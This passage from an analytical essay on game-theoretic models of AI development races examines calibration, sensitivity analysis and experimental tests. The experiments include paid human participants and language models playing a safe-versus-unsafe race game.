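With $w$ at 0.5, the threshold is 25 when $D$ is 100 and 137.5 when $D$ is 1,000, so it again depends on the size of the disaster. That dependence disappears only when $w$ is exactly zero. Tan defends setting $w$ to zero by saying that he models a race that has already begun, in which a rival accelerates by default. This may be reasonable for the last few weeks before a deployment, but much less so for a decision about next year's research, when a rival still has time to change course.

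*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two countries that would share a disaster, but lets both of them pause. Racing has a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing has none. When the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the prize, each country is better off pausing whatever the other does. When it is somewhat less severe, mutual pausing and mutual racing can both be stable, and the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether a larger disaster is a deterrent, mainly because this one makes the rival's deployment a choice while the other treats it as certain.

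### What the extra detail costs

Each of these models makes simplifications elsewhere to accommodate its new feature. The pacing model assumes that profits grow exponentially with capability, so another unit of capability raises profits by the same percentage at every stage of the race. A firm's decision then depends only on its distance from the threshold and from its rival, which makes the exact limits possible. If each improvement were worth less than the last, the temptation to race would shrink as technology advanced, and no single pair of limits would apply to the whole race.

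The players also stay almost identical. The firms in the pacing model differ only in how much progress they have made, and Stafford and colleagues' countries learn at the same rate. This symmetry keeps the models tractable, but Tan's model shows that relaxing it can matter. Suppose each country believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's with probability only 0.7. The cost of disaster then no longer cancels out. It encourages racing, because each country wants to deploy before a rival it considers less careful. With $I$ at 10 and $D$ at 100, the value at which a country prefers to lead falls from 12.5 to zero.

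Policymakers may be more troubled by getting two equilibria when they wanted one prediction. Suppose a government asks whether two firms will race when the effective hazard is 3% a year. In the earlier example, the firms may race until a disaster or may never take any risk, and nothing in the pacing model favours either outcome. Allowing firms to respond to everything that has happened so far adds more equilibria. For some values, the firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to move ahead while the other waits.

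Simple models can also have more than one equilibrium, as the two-laboratory table did over one range. Letting firms react to each other makes this more common, because what a firm should do today then depends on what it expects its rival to do for the rest of the race. Modellers can get a single answer only by adding a rule for choosing among equilibria. Han and colleagues' copying rule does this for their population of developers. Stafford and colleagues study the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, to show that even the best case can be dangerous. A reader who treated that risk as a forecast would underestimate the danger, especially when incentives are in a middle range, where they found the largest gaps between the safest and riskiest equilibria. A modeller with no good reason to prefer one equilibrium should report both the safest and the riskiest.

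Adding features one at a time can also miss how they interact. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection helps when firms are sure that their rivals are rational, but it can do harm when they are only fairly sure. A modeller who had added detection and trust in separate versions would not have found this. Even a model with many features can leave out an interaction that matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leading and a following country, with more than twenty symbols for such things as computing power, safety knowledge and catch-up times. A wider lead gives the leader longer to respond if the follower breaks the agreement, but it might also tilt any later race in the leader's favour, which would work against the agreement. The model does not link the two effects, so it does not show whether a wider lead helps the agreement on balance.

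### When to stop adding features

A modeller can always add another feature, so they need a rule for when to stop. A sensible rule is to keep a feature only if it changes the answer to the question being studied and someone can observe it or at least put limits on it.

A modeller can often check whether a feature changes the answer without solving the full model, by trying the feature's smallest and largest plausible values. Suppose the question is whether two firms could keep to a safe pace, and that firms release their systems within a year of building them. In the earlier table, at a hazard of 3% a year, pacing can last with any release delay up to 3.9 years, so the modeller can leave the delay out. At 2.1%, pacing fails once the delay exceeds four months, so the model has to include it.

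One feature of Tan's model that fails this test is the random path that the value of AGI follows over time. The path has its own growth rate and volatility, as is usual in the branch of finance he draws on. Neither of his thresholds depends on the growth rate or the volatility, and he notes that a different random process would leave the thresholds unchanged. A reader who wants to know whether a bigger disaster deters deployment can therefore ignore the random path. It would be needed to work out when deployment should happen, which Tan leaves to future work.

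The number of markets in which each developer competes passes the test for some questions, because it changes how much regulation a large industry needs and a regulator can count the markets. It is harder to establish whether success in those markets adds up, although company accounts might show whether the largest firms do better in each market or only compete in more markets. The network adds nothing to a model of a race between three laboratories that all compete in the same market.

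Some features change the answer, but nobody can observe them or put bounds on their values. One example is the probability that a rival would never stop, since a firm that intends to stop later looks the same as one that does not. Putting a guess into the equations would give a precise result that depends entirely on the guess. It is better to leave the feature out of the main model and solve separate cases for high and low trust, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on trusting the rival.

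## Putting numbers into a race model

To estimate the size of an effect and not only its direction, a modeller needs numbers that describe the real situation. Few exist for AI, so modellers often calibrate their models, choosing numbers that make the model reproduce selected facts or judgements.

Gan calibrated the model behind the earlier results on the number of laboratories. He mainly asks how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule that sets the share of computing power each may spend on capability research. Two of the figures in his results are inputs to the model: three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through a dangerous period of development, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. From these, he calculates that a common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

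### Where each number comes from

Modellers can measure some parameters, such as how fast a company's stock of chips is growing. For others they rely on expert judgement. They can also assume a value because it seems reasonable, as Han and colleagues did when they made unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Or they can fit a parameter, which means finding the value that makes the model reproduce a chosen target.

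A fitted parameter absorbs any error in its target or in the rest of the model. Fitted parameters can still look the most scientific because they come with many decimal places. For example, Gan's fitted value for how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning is 0.075034. The table sorts his main parameters by origin.

| Origin | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Measured | None |
| Expert judgement | An 18-month takeoff at full speed; a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed; a 40% risk if the government caps risk; three companies |
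| Assumed | Computing power doubles every six months; laboratories spend 50% of it on capability research and 5% on safety; the discount rate is 0.25% a month; the prize is half of everything at stake; half the hazard comes from using systems and half from training stronger ones |
| Fitted | The initial speed of research; the scale of the hazard; the value of safety research; the effect of a head start on the odds of winning |

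All four judgements come from one worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Takeoff here means the period between the first AI that fully automates coding and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the example, risk assessors expect takeoff to last 1.5 years at full speed and to carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With a cap on the risk each company may run, they would expect a chance of around 40%. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and describes itself as "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of the safety problem. Gan likewise presents his baseline as a scenario, not an estimate.

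### Fitting the value of safety research

To use the two probabilities, Gan converts them into cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over all the months of takeoff. If the cumulative hazard is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1-e^{-H}.$$

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40% corresponds to 0.511.

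Gan then assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues, would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. In his model, $t$ months of safety research multiply all later hazard by $e^{-\sigma t}$, where $\sigma$ is the safety yield. The pause itself adds a hazard of about 0.018, because existing systems stay in use. The safety yield therefore has to satisfy

$$0.018 + 1.386\,e^{-12\sigma} = 0.511,$$

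which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.086. Each extra month of safety research then removes about 8% of the hazard that remains.

The weak step is applying the AI Futures Project's 40% to a pause, which Gan acknowledges is a modelling assumption. The 40% describes a regime in which assessors keep estimating each company's risk and the government limits it. The group expects such a regime to slow companies down and also to encourage them to withdraw misbehaving systems, choose safer designs and pay for better monitoring. If those measures account for part of the drop from 75% to 40%, a month of delay is worth less than the fitted yield implies.

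The other fits work in the same way. The length of takeoff sets the initial speed of research, the 75% sets the scale of the hazard, and the assumed 50% research share sets the effect of a head start. The model has one adjustable parameter for each target, so it can match a wide range of targets exactly whether or not it describes AI well, and matching these targets is no evidence that it does.

### When is one more month of delay worth it?

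The model's main calculation compares the reduction in hazard from a month of delay with the delay's disadvantages. Let $V$ be the drop in cumulative hazard if every laboratory takes one month longer. If $V$ is 1%, cumulative hazard falls by 0.01.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories arrive a month later together, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The only cost is that everyone waits another month for what is at stake. With a monthly discount rate of $r$, waiting costs a fraction $r$ of its value, so delay is worthwhile when

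$$V \ge r.$$

With $r$ at 0.25%, the industry accepts any month that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

Suppose instead that each of $N$ laboratories decides for itself, but the prize goes to one of them by lottery. Each produces $1/N$ of the hazard, so one that delays alone lowers the total by only $V/N$. It still bears the full cost of waiting. It accepts the month when $V/N \ge r$, or

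$$V \ge Nr.$$

For three laboratories, this is 0.75%.

A laboratory that delays alone also loses ground to its rivals. Gan assumes that each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. With $\kappa$ at 0.075, a one-month lead raises the odds by about 8%, and a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

To put a price on the lost ground, suppose that each laboratory has a business worth 100 that it keeps even if it loses, and that the prize is worth 300. Three level laboratories each have a one-third chance of the prize, so each has 200 at stake. A month's delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it 5, or 2.5% of its stake. In general, the loss is a fraction $\kappa\pi(N-1)/N$ of the stake, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. Adding the cost of waiting gives

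$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r+\frac{\kappa\pi(N-1)}{N}, \quad\text{or}\quad V \ge Nr+\kappa\pi(N-1).$$

With three laboratories and $\pi$ at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. This is the hurdle from the earlier discussion of how many laboratories a race has, and it is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

In the baseline, $V$ falls as laboratories slow down, because the extra safety research leaves less hazard to remove. Laboratories therefore keep slowing down until $V$ falls to their hurdle. The table shows where they stop under each arrangement.

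| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate decisions, prize by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The model was built to reproduce the first row, so only the other rows are results. Those results depend on conditions that the headline comparison of 75% and 6% leaves out.

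The common rule cuts the research share by a factor of about 800, yet takeoff lasts less than four times as long, partly because computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubles every six months, it has grown nearly 3,000-fold by month 69, so even 0.06% of it supports a good deal of research. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, takeoff would take longer with the same research share.

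Another is that the industry can wait more than four extra years. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted development, China would take about a year to catch up. If that estimate is right, the last row is a better guide to what an American rule could achieve alone, and the risk in that row is still 47%.

The common rule is also the best one for the laboratories, but it may not be the best one for society. Gan leaves out what customers gain from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the laboratories. He also counts only the danger during takeoff, so the 6% holds only if the danger ends when takeoff does.

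### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

Racing laboratories have two reasons to hurry that an industry under a common rule does not have. A head start helps them win the prize, and each bears only a third of the hazard it creates. Gan removes these reasons one at a time to separate their effects. Each cell in the table below gives the resulting hurdle and chance of catastrophe.

| | Each laboratory counts all the hazard it creates | Each laboratory counts a third of it |
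|---|---|---|
| **Prize by lottery** | 0.25% a month, 6% risk | 0.75% a month, 12% risk |
| **A head start helps to win the prize** | 2.75% a month, 33% risk | 8.3% a month, 75% risk |

The
 race, in the bottom right, has a risk 69 percentage points higher than the common rule, in the top left. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points, only 39% of the gap.

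Both percentages are correct. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times the reduction in hazard to accept the same sacrifice. Dividing the risk between them is a little like dividing a rectangle's area between its width and its height. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65%, but no policy would have that effect. A policymaker who can remove only one cause would learn more from the table, which gives a risk of 12% without the contest and 33% if laboratories count all their own hazard.

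The contest also accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle, or 94%. Gan warns that the calibration target largely determines this number. He assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. At that share, a month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the shared hazard can explain why laboratories would turn down a reduction of 0.75%, but no more. The fit attributes the rest to the contest for the prize, even if laboratories actually hurry because their managers underestimate the danger.

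The answer also changes if takeoff is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calibration with a 25% risk at full speed, and lowers the risk after a pause to 10% so that the pause still removes the same proportion of the risk.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle (% a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
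| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the claim that a common rule makes takeoff slower and safer still holds. The claim that the contest causes most of the danger no longer holds, because the shared hazard is on average the larger cause.

### Inputs that the model cannot fit

No value of $\kappa$ makes laboratories choose the assumed 50% research share if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

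Delay gives researchers more time to learn about safety but also prolongs exposure to existing systems. With an 18-month takeoff and 50% of computing power spent on research, a month of delay reduces the danger by 10.8% through learning and increases it by 2.6% through longer exposure. If takeoff lasts nine months, the same total danger occurs in half the time, so the increase from each month of exposure rises to 6.4%, while the benefit of learning barely changes. $V$ then peaks when laboratories spend 16% of their computing power on research, and falls beyond that. Fitting $\kappa$ to a 50% share would make that share a laboratory's worst choice instead of its best. The laboratory would do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by racing at the maximum.

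The median forecasts for this period in the AI Futures Project's model, which Gan cites, run from 9 to 18 months. The calibration therefore fails for much of the range that the project considers plausible. This failure shows only that a 50% research share is inconsistent with the model's other assumptions. Competition still matters in a short takeoff. When Gan keeps $\kappa$ at 0.075 and shortens takeoff to nine months, laboratories spend the maximum of 95% on research and the risk is 77%.

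The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. If it is 10%, a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by only 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that laboratories would require even if the prize were a lottery. They would exceed 50% research without any contest, so the contest would explain nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that put the median risk from AI at 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk in his model should be higher because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. Anyone who thinks the risk is about 10% even in a full-speed takeoff can't use his calibration.

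### Refitting can hide a sensitive input

Sensitivity analysis means varying an input, solving the model again and recording how much the result changes. In a calibrated model, the analyst also has to decide whether to refit the other parameters each time, and this decision can affect the result more than the change in the input does.

For example, suppose the prize is a quarter of everything at stake instead of half. If the analyst refits $\kappa$ to the 50% research share, $\kappa$ doubles and the laboratories race just as before, because only the product of $\kappa$ and the prize's share affects their hurdle. But when Gan keeps $\kappa$ fixed, the research share falls from 50% to 8% and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

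Refitting also explains why some of his checks change nothing at all. He finds that a different level of safety spending, or a different formula for its returns, leaves every number the same. This looks like robustness, but he refits the safety yield each time, and the new yield makes up for the change. A better test holds the other parameters fixed and changes the yield directly:

| Safety yield | Risk when laboratories race | Risk under a common rule |
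|---|---|---|
| A quarter lower | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 75% | 5.8% |
| A quarter higher | 66% | 4.9% |
| Twice as high | 44% | 3.5% |

The common rule is far safer in every row, but the risk from racing ranges from 44% to 89%. At half the baseline yield, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all the laboratories choose the same research share.

### The argument over climate models

Climate economists have a similar problem with uncertain numbers. Their integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis".

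Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, complains mainly that arbitrary inputs look precise once they have passed through a model. He compares two well-known estimates of the social cost of carbon. William Nordhaus put it at 11 dollars a ton, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than 200. They used different models, but the main reason for the gap was that Stern discounted future damage at a much lower rate. Economists don't agree on the right rate, so a modeller who wants a strict climate policy can choose a low one and give the result what Pindyck calls a "veneer of scientific legitimacy".

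Modellers often handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer solves the model thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, and reports the spread of results. Pindyck objects that the modeller has to invent the probabilities too. He tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and got very different estimates of what preventing it would be worth. Random draws also can't correct a wrong formula. One widely used model makes economic damage depend on the square of the temperature rise, and he argues that neither theory nor data favours the square over the cube. The two formulas may give similar damage for a small rise but very different damage for a large one.

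Gan's formula for safety research has the same weakness. After a pause of $t$ months, he multiplies later hazard by $e^{-0.086t}$, so every month removes the same proportion of what remains. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, later hazard might instead be divided by $1+0.151t$. Both formulas give a risk of 40% after a 12-month pause, so both fit the calibration target equally well. After a 51-month pause, which adds as much time as the common rule does, his formula gives a risk of about 4% and the alternative about 18%. Varying the safety yield in his formula would not reveal this difference.

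### What explicit numbers are good for

Defenders of climate models reply that a visible assumption is easier to challenge than a hidden one. An article in the magazine Resources argues that the models' simplifications are stated openly, and that government economists use several discount rates to show how much the choice matters. John Weyant attributes the uncertainty mainly to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, which would remain even if the models were abandoned.

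Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, add that policymakers need a number and some measure of its uncertainty. They give the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which set fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006. The agency left out the benefit of lower carbon emissions because published estimates varied so much, which in effect valued that benefit at zero. A federal appeals court sent the rule back in 2008, partly because the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

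Pindyck's own example supports the defenders on one point. He can trace the gap between 11 and 200 dollars to the discount rate only because both economists had to state one. Similarly, someone who doubts Gan's 6% can point to the 40% target, the formula for safety research or the growth of computing power, and work out how much each matters. A disagreement over the claim that a slowdown would make AI "much safer" would be much harder to trace to its source.

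Pindyck accepts that experts must supply the inputs, but he wants the calculation to be simple enough for anyone to follow. In his example, he assigns probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5% to climate disasters that would cut output by 10%, 30% and 50% in fifty years. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. Discounted at 1% a year, it is worth 4.6% today, and at 5% a year only 0.7%. The discount rate still dominates the result, but its effect is easy to see. Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and concluded that the models were still the best tool available for setting an official value.

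The case for detailed numbers is weaker for AI races than for the climate. Pindyck concedes that physical science allows a reasoned argument about how much the planet will warm. Modellers have no comparable basis for estimating how quickly safety research reduces the risk of AI takeover. An explicit model can still show what someone's beliefs imply and whether they are consistent. Modellers could also combine it with Pindyck's approach by asking several experts directly how dangerous a 69-month takeoff would be. If most of them said 30%, the model's 6% would look more like a product of the formula than a consequence of their views.

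### Reporting a calibrated result

A modeller who reports a single baseline should also report how much the result varies across the inputs that informed people consider plausible. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6% in the baseline, and from 25% to 4% in the lower case. The second reduction is less than a third of the first in percentage points, so a reader who saw only the baseline would overestimate what the policy achieves. The modeller should report both orders of removal for the same reason.

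Openly varying a few important inputs is often more useful than running a large simulation. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes Pindyck's view that, when even the equations are in doubt, a simple sensitivity analysis is more informative and transparent than a Monte Carlo simulation. A sensitivity analysis should change at least one formula as well as the numbers, especially where the model extrapolates far beyond its target. It should also state whether the modeller refitted the other parameters after each change.

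Papers should report failed fits in their main results. Gan mentions the 13-month and 12% limits in his introduction and explains them in an appendix. Without these limits, a reader who saw a table of successful fits would think the calibration works for any reasonable belief about takeoff.

The result should be stated with the assumptions it depends on. For example, if a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe, if a year's pause would cut that risk to 40%, and if safety research keeps removing hazard at the same rate for years, then a common rule would reduce the risk to about 6%. This is more accurate than "competition raises the risk of catastrophe from 6% to 75%", which sounds like a measurement, and it lets readers who reject one of the assumptions see which part of the calculation to redo.

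Calibrations should also change as evidence arrives. Metcalf and Stock recommend a process for updating estimates of the social cost of carbon. The American government's central estimate for emissions in 2020 rose by 65% between its 2010 and 2016 reports, partly because the models had new damage functions. Measurements could similarly replace some of the assumptions in race models. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors inside AI companies check how the companies divide their computing power. The auditors' reports could replace the assumed 50% research share with an observed one, although the risk of catastrophe at that share would still be a matter of judgement.

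## Testing race models against behaviour

A model calibrated to facts its builder chose will reproduce them, so those facts cannot test it. A test needs a possible observation that the model rules out, and race models differ in how much they rule out. The table gives some of the clearer cases.

| Claim | Where it appears | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Care slows developers down | AI race models in general | Hurried work turns out to be as careful as unhurried work |
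| Developers respond to their rivals | Models with repeated choices | A developer's effort has nothing to do with its rivals' effort |
| A leader with a larger lead takes more precautions | Armstrong and colleagues, with all capabilities known | Leaders cut as many corners when far ahead as when barely ahead |
| A firm that falls far enough behind stops trying | Harris and Vickers | Firms that are far behind work as hard as anyone |
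| Unsafe work dies out above a certain risk of disaster | Han and colleagues | Developers are as unsafe well above that risk as below it |

Some models rule out very little behaviour. The pacing model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) allows both racing and pacing when the hazard is moderate, so observing either one would not count against it. Its predictions are more definite at lower and higher hazards, but checking them requires knowing the hazard, which nobody can measure for a real laboratory.

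In an experiment, the researcher sets the hazard and the prize. Experiments can therefore test how people respond to the incentives in a race model, but not whether AI developers face those incentives. Data from real industries can show whether the incentives exist, though other causes are harder to rule out.

### An AI race played for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the baseline race of Han and colleagues into a game for paid participants. They recruited 471 people through the online study website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each person played the role of a company in a single race against a stranger.

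In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. These are the payoffs in Han and colleagues' example without detection. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

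A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table compares what fixed behaviour earns on average, in points, with how often people chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

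| Maximum risk | Two players who are always safe | Two players who are always unsafe | Always unsafe, against an always-safe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two sets of hypotheses. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to help predict unsafe choices. To measure that attitude, they had each participant pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. But participants chose Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%, and the gamble they picked did not predict their unsafe choices.

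The first result is a problem for any model in which behaviour closely follows the level of risk, but less of a problem for equilibrium theory. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both outcomes are equilibria at any maximum risk between 52% and 92%. Both groups fall within that range, so the theory does not predict that they will behave differently.

A mixture of safe and unsafe choices can also be sensible. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe choice runs a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. But if both players make one unsafe choice, neither gets ahead, and each has a reason to make another.

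The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often than the others. This difference is significant in tests that treat every participant as independent, but partners influenced each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow for this and for participants' backgrounds, the level of risk has no significant effect. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

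### Did falling behind make people less safe?

After finding no support for either set of hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their regressions estimated the odds of an unsafe choice, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a safe one. The odds were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's safe choice would therefore have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

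The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 26% lower |
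| Only the rival unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both unsafe | 23% higher |

Among players who had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were therefore more likely to choose Unsafe next, but among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The figure for two safe players is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice.

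The rules of the game could also lead players who fall behind to choose Unsafe more often, even if they have no fear of losing. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is too far behind to catch up can choose Unsafe without that risk and earn an extra 1.4 points a round. Limiting setbacks to winners suits Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but not Gan's model, where any laboratory can cause one.

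The effect of the rival's last move is better supported, but its size is uncertain. The preregistered regression gives each pair its own general tendency to be unsafe. If a player has just been safe, a rival's unsafe move raises the odds that the player will be unsafe next by only a third in this regression, and the effect just misses significance. In a similar regression without the pair tendencies, the increase is 90%. Players were paired at random, so a shared tendency probably grew out of their earlier moves. The regression can't show which player started it, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

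The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because everyone in it had a rival. Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so some people may have chosen it for that reason alone. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need a group who played the same game without a rival.

### Why a later fit counts for less

Many participants began with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. None of the three strategies in Han and colleagues' baseline does this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. They report that the new model reproduces the pattern across the three groups.

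How well the four-strategy model matches people's behaviour depends on how strongly it assumes developers copy success. When copying is strong, the model predicts that almost every choice is unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and almost none at 90%. People behaved the same at both risk levels. The best-fitting version assumes weak copying, with a strength $\beta$ of 0.01, and adds a 5% chance of trying a strategy at random. At that strength, a developer that sees another earning 10 points more has a 52.5% chance of adopting the other's strategy.

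So much noise makes the fit less impressive. If players chose among the four strategies completely at random, half of all choices in every group would be unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. That is already fairly close to the 56% to 64% in the experiment, so the payoffs only have to account for the difference.

A fit made after the results is weaker evidence than a prediction because it has less chance of failing. The researchers already knew the unsafe rates at 60% and 90% when they revised the strategies, and they chose the amount of noise to match the data from all three groups. Other revisions might have matched equally well, such as adding a strategy that chooses Unsafe whenever it is behind, which they left out to keep the model simple. The fit is no reason to prefer copying to this alternative.

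The 10% group is a partial exception. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after the first results because their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk, and people did behave less safely there. This prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for the model. But nearly any model predicts more unsafe work when the risk is lower, so the result does little to favour this one over others. A stronger test would keep the four strategies and the fitted numbers unchanged and predict behaviour in a new version of the game, such as one in which losers can also suffer a setback.

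### Laggards in patent-race experiments

Economists had tested patent-race models in the laboratory long before this. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a version of Harris and Vickers's model in which firms invest over several stages and progress is uncertain. Players who were level invested more near the end of the race, as the theory predicts, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so being level may not have been the reason. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Zizzo concludes that the evidence gives the theory only limited support.

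The results of a newer experiment match its theory more closely. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had people play ten races each, choosing no effort, low effort or high effort in every round. A player gained extra knowledge if both players made an effort. The theory predicts that players make the highest effort when they are level and that a player two or more steps behind gives up. In the experiment, level players tried hardest, leaders tried less and followers tried least.

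Followers in the patent race eased off, whereas the AI race experiment provides some evidence that followers take more risks. The two results are compatible because slowing down saves a follower money in only one of the games. In a patent race, a follower that gives up saves the cost of further research. In the AI race game, Unsafe is faster and more profitable in the short run, so a follower saves nothing by slowing down. A real AI laboratory faces both situations, since it spends money to train a larger model but saves money if it cuts a month of safety tests. A laboratory that falls behind might therefore spend less on both research and safety.

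Practice also mattered. Kassab and Xie found that play moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of their sessions. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played only one race, so some may have ignored the difference between 60% and 90% because they had no experience of what it meant. But experience may not remove the problem entirely. Reviewing earlier work, Kassab and Xie describe a patent-race experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues in which people also responded less to the numbers in the game than equilibrium theory predicts. Their behaviour was closer to the predictions of a theory in which people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

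### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race from the online experiment and compared seven of them with 340 of the human players. They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The table gives the results for people and for six of the seven language models.

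| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

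GPT-5.4-nano has almost the same average as people but responds very little to its rival, so a model can match the human average without behaving like people. People also varied far more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records of play into eleven patterns. The human players used all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. An experimenter who replaced people with copies of one language model would lose most of this variety.

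It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. There is no equivalent test of the seven larger models, so their choices may or may not reflect an understanding of the incentives.

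Small changes to the instructions can matter more than the incentives. Telling a language model that it represents a very cautious or a very bold executive changed its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get results that support nearly any claim about racing by choosing how to describe the executive. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

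Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. These figures are weak evidence on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. Language models may still help find mistakes in an experiment before people take part, but their choices are not evidence about what the people who run AI companies would do.

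### Did earlier industries really race?

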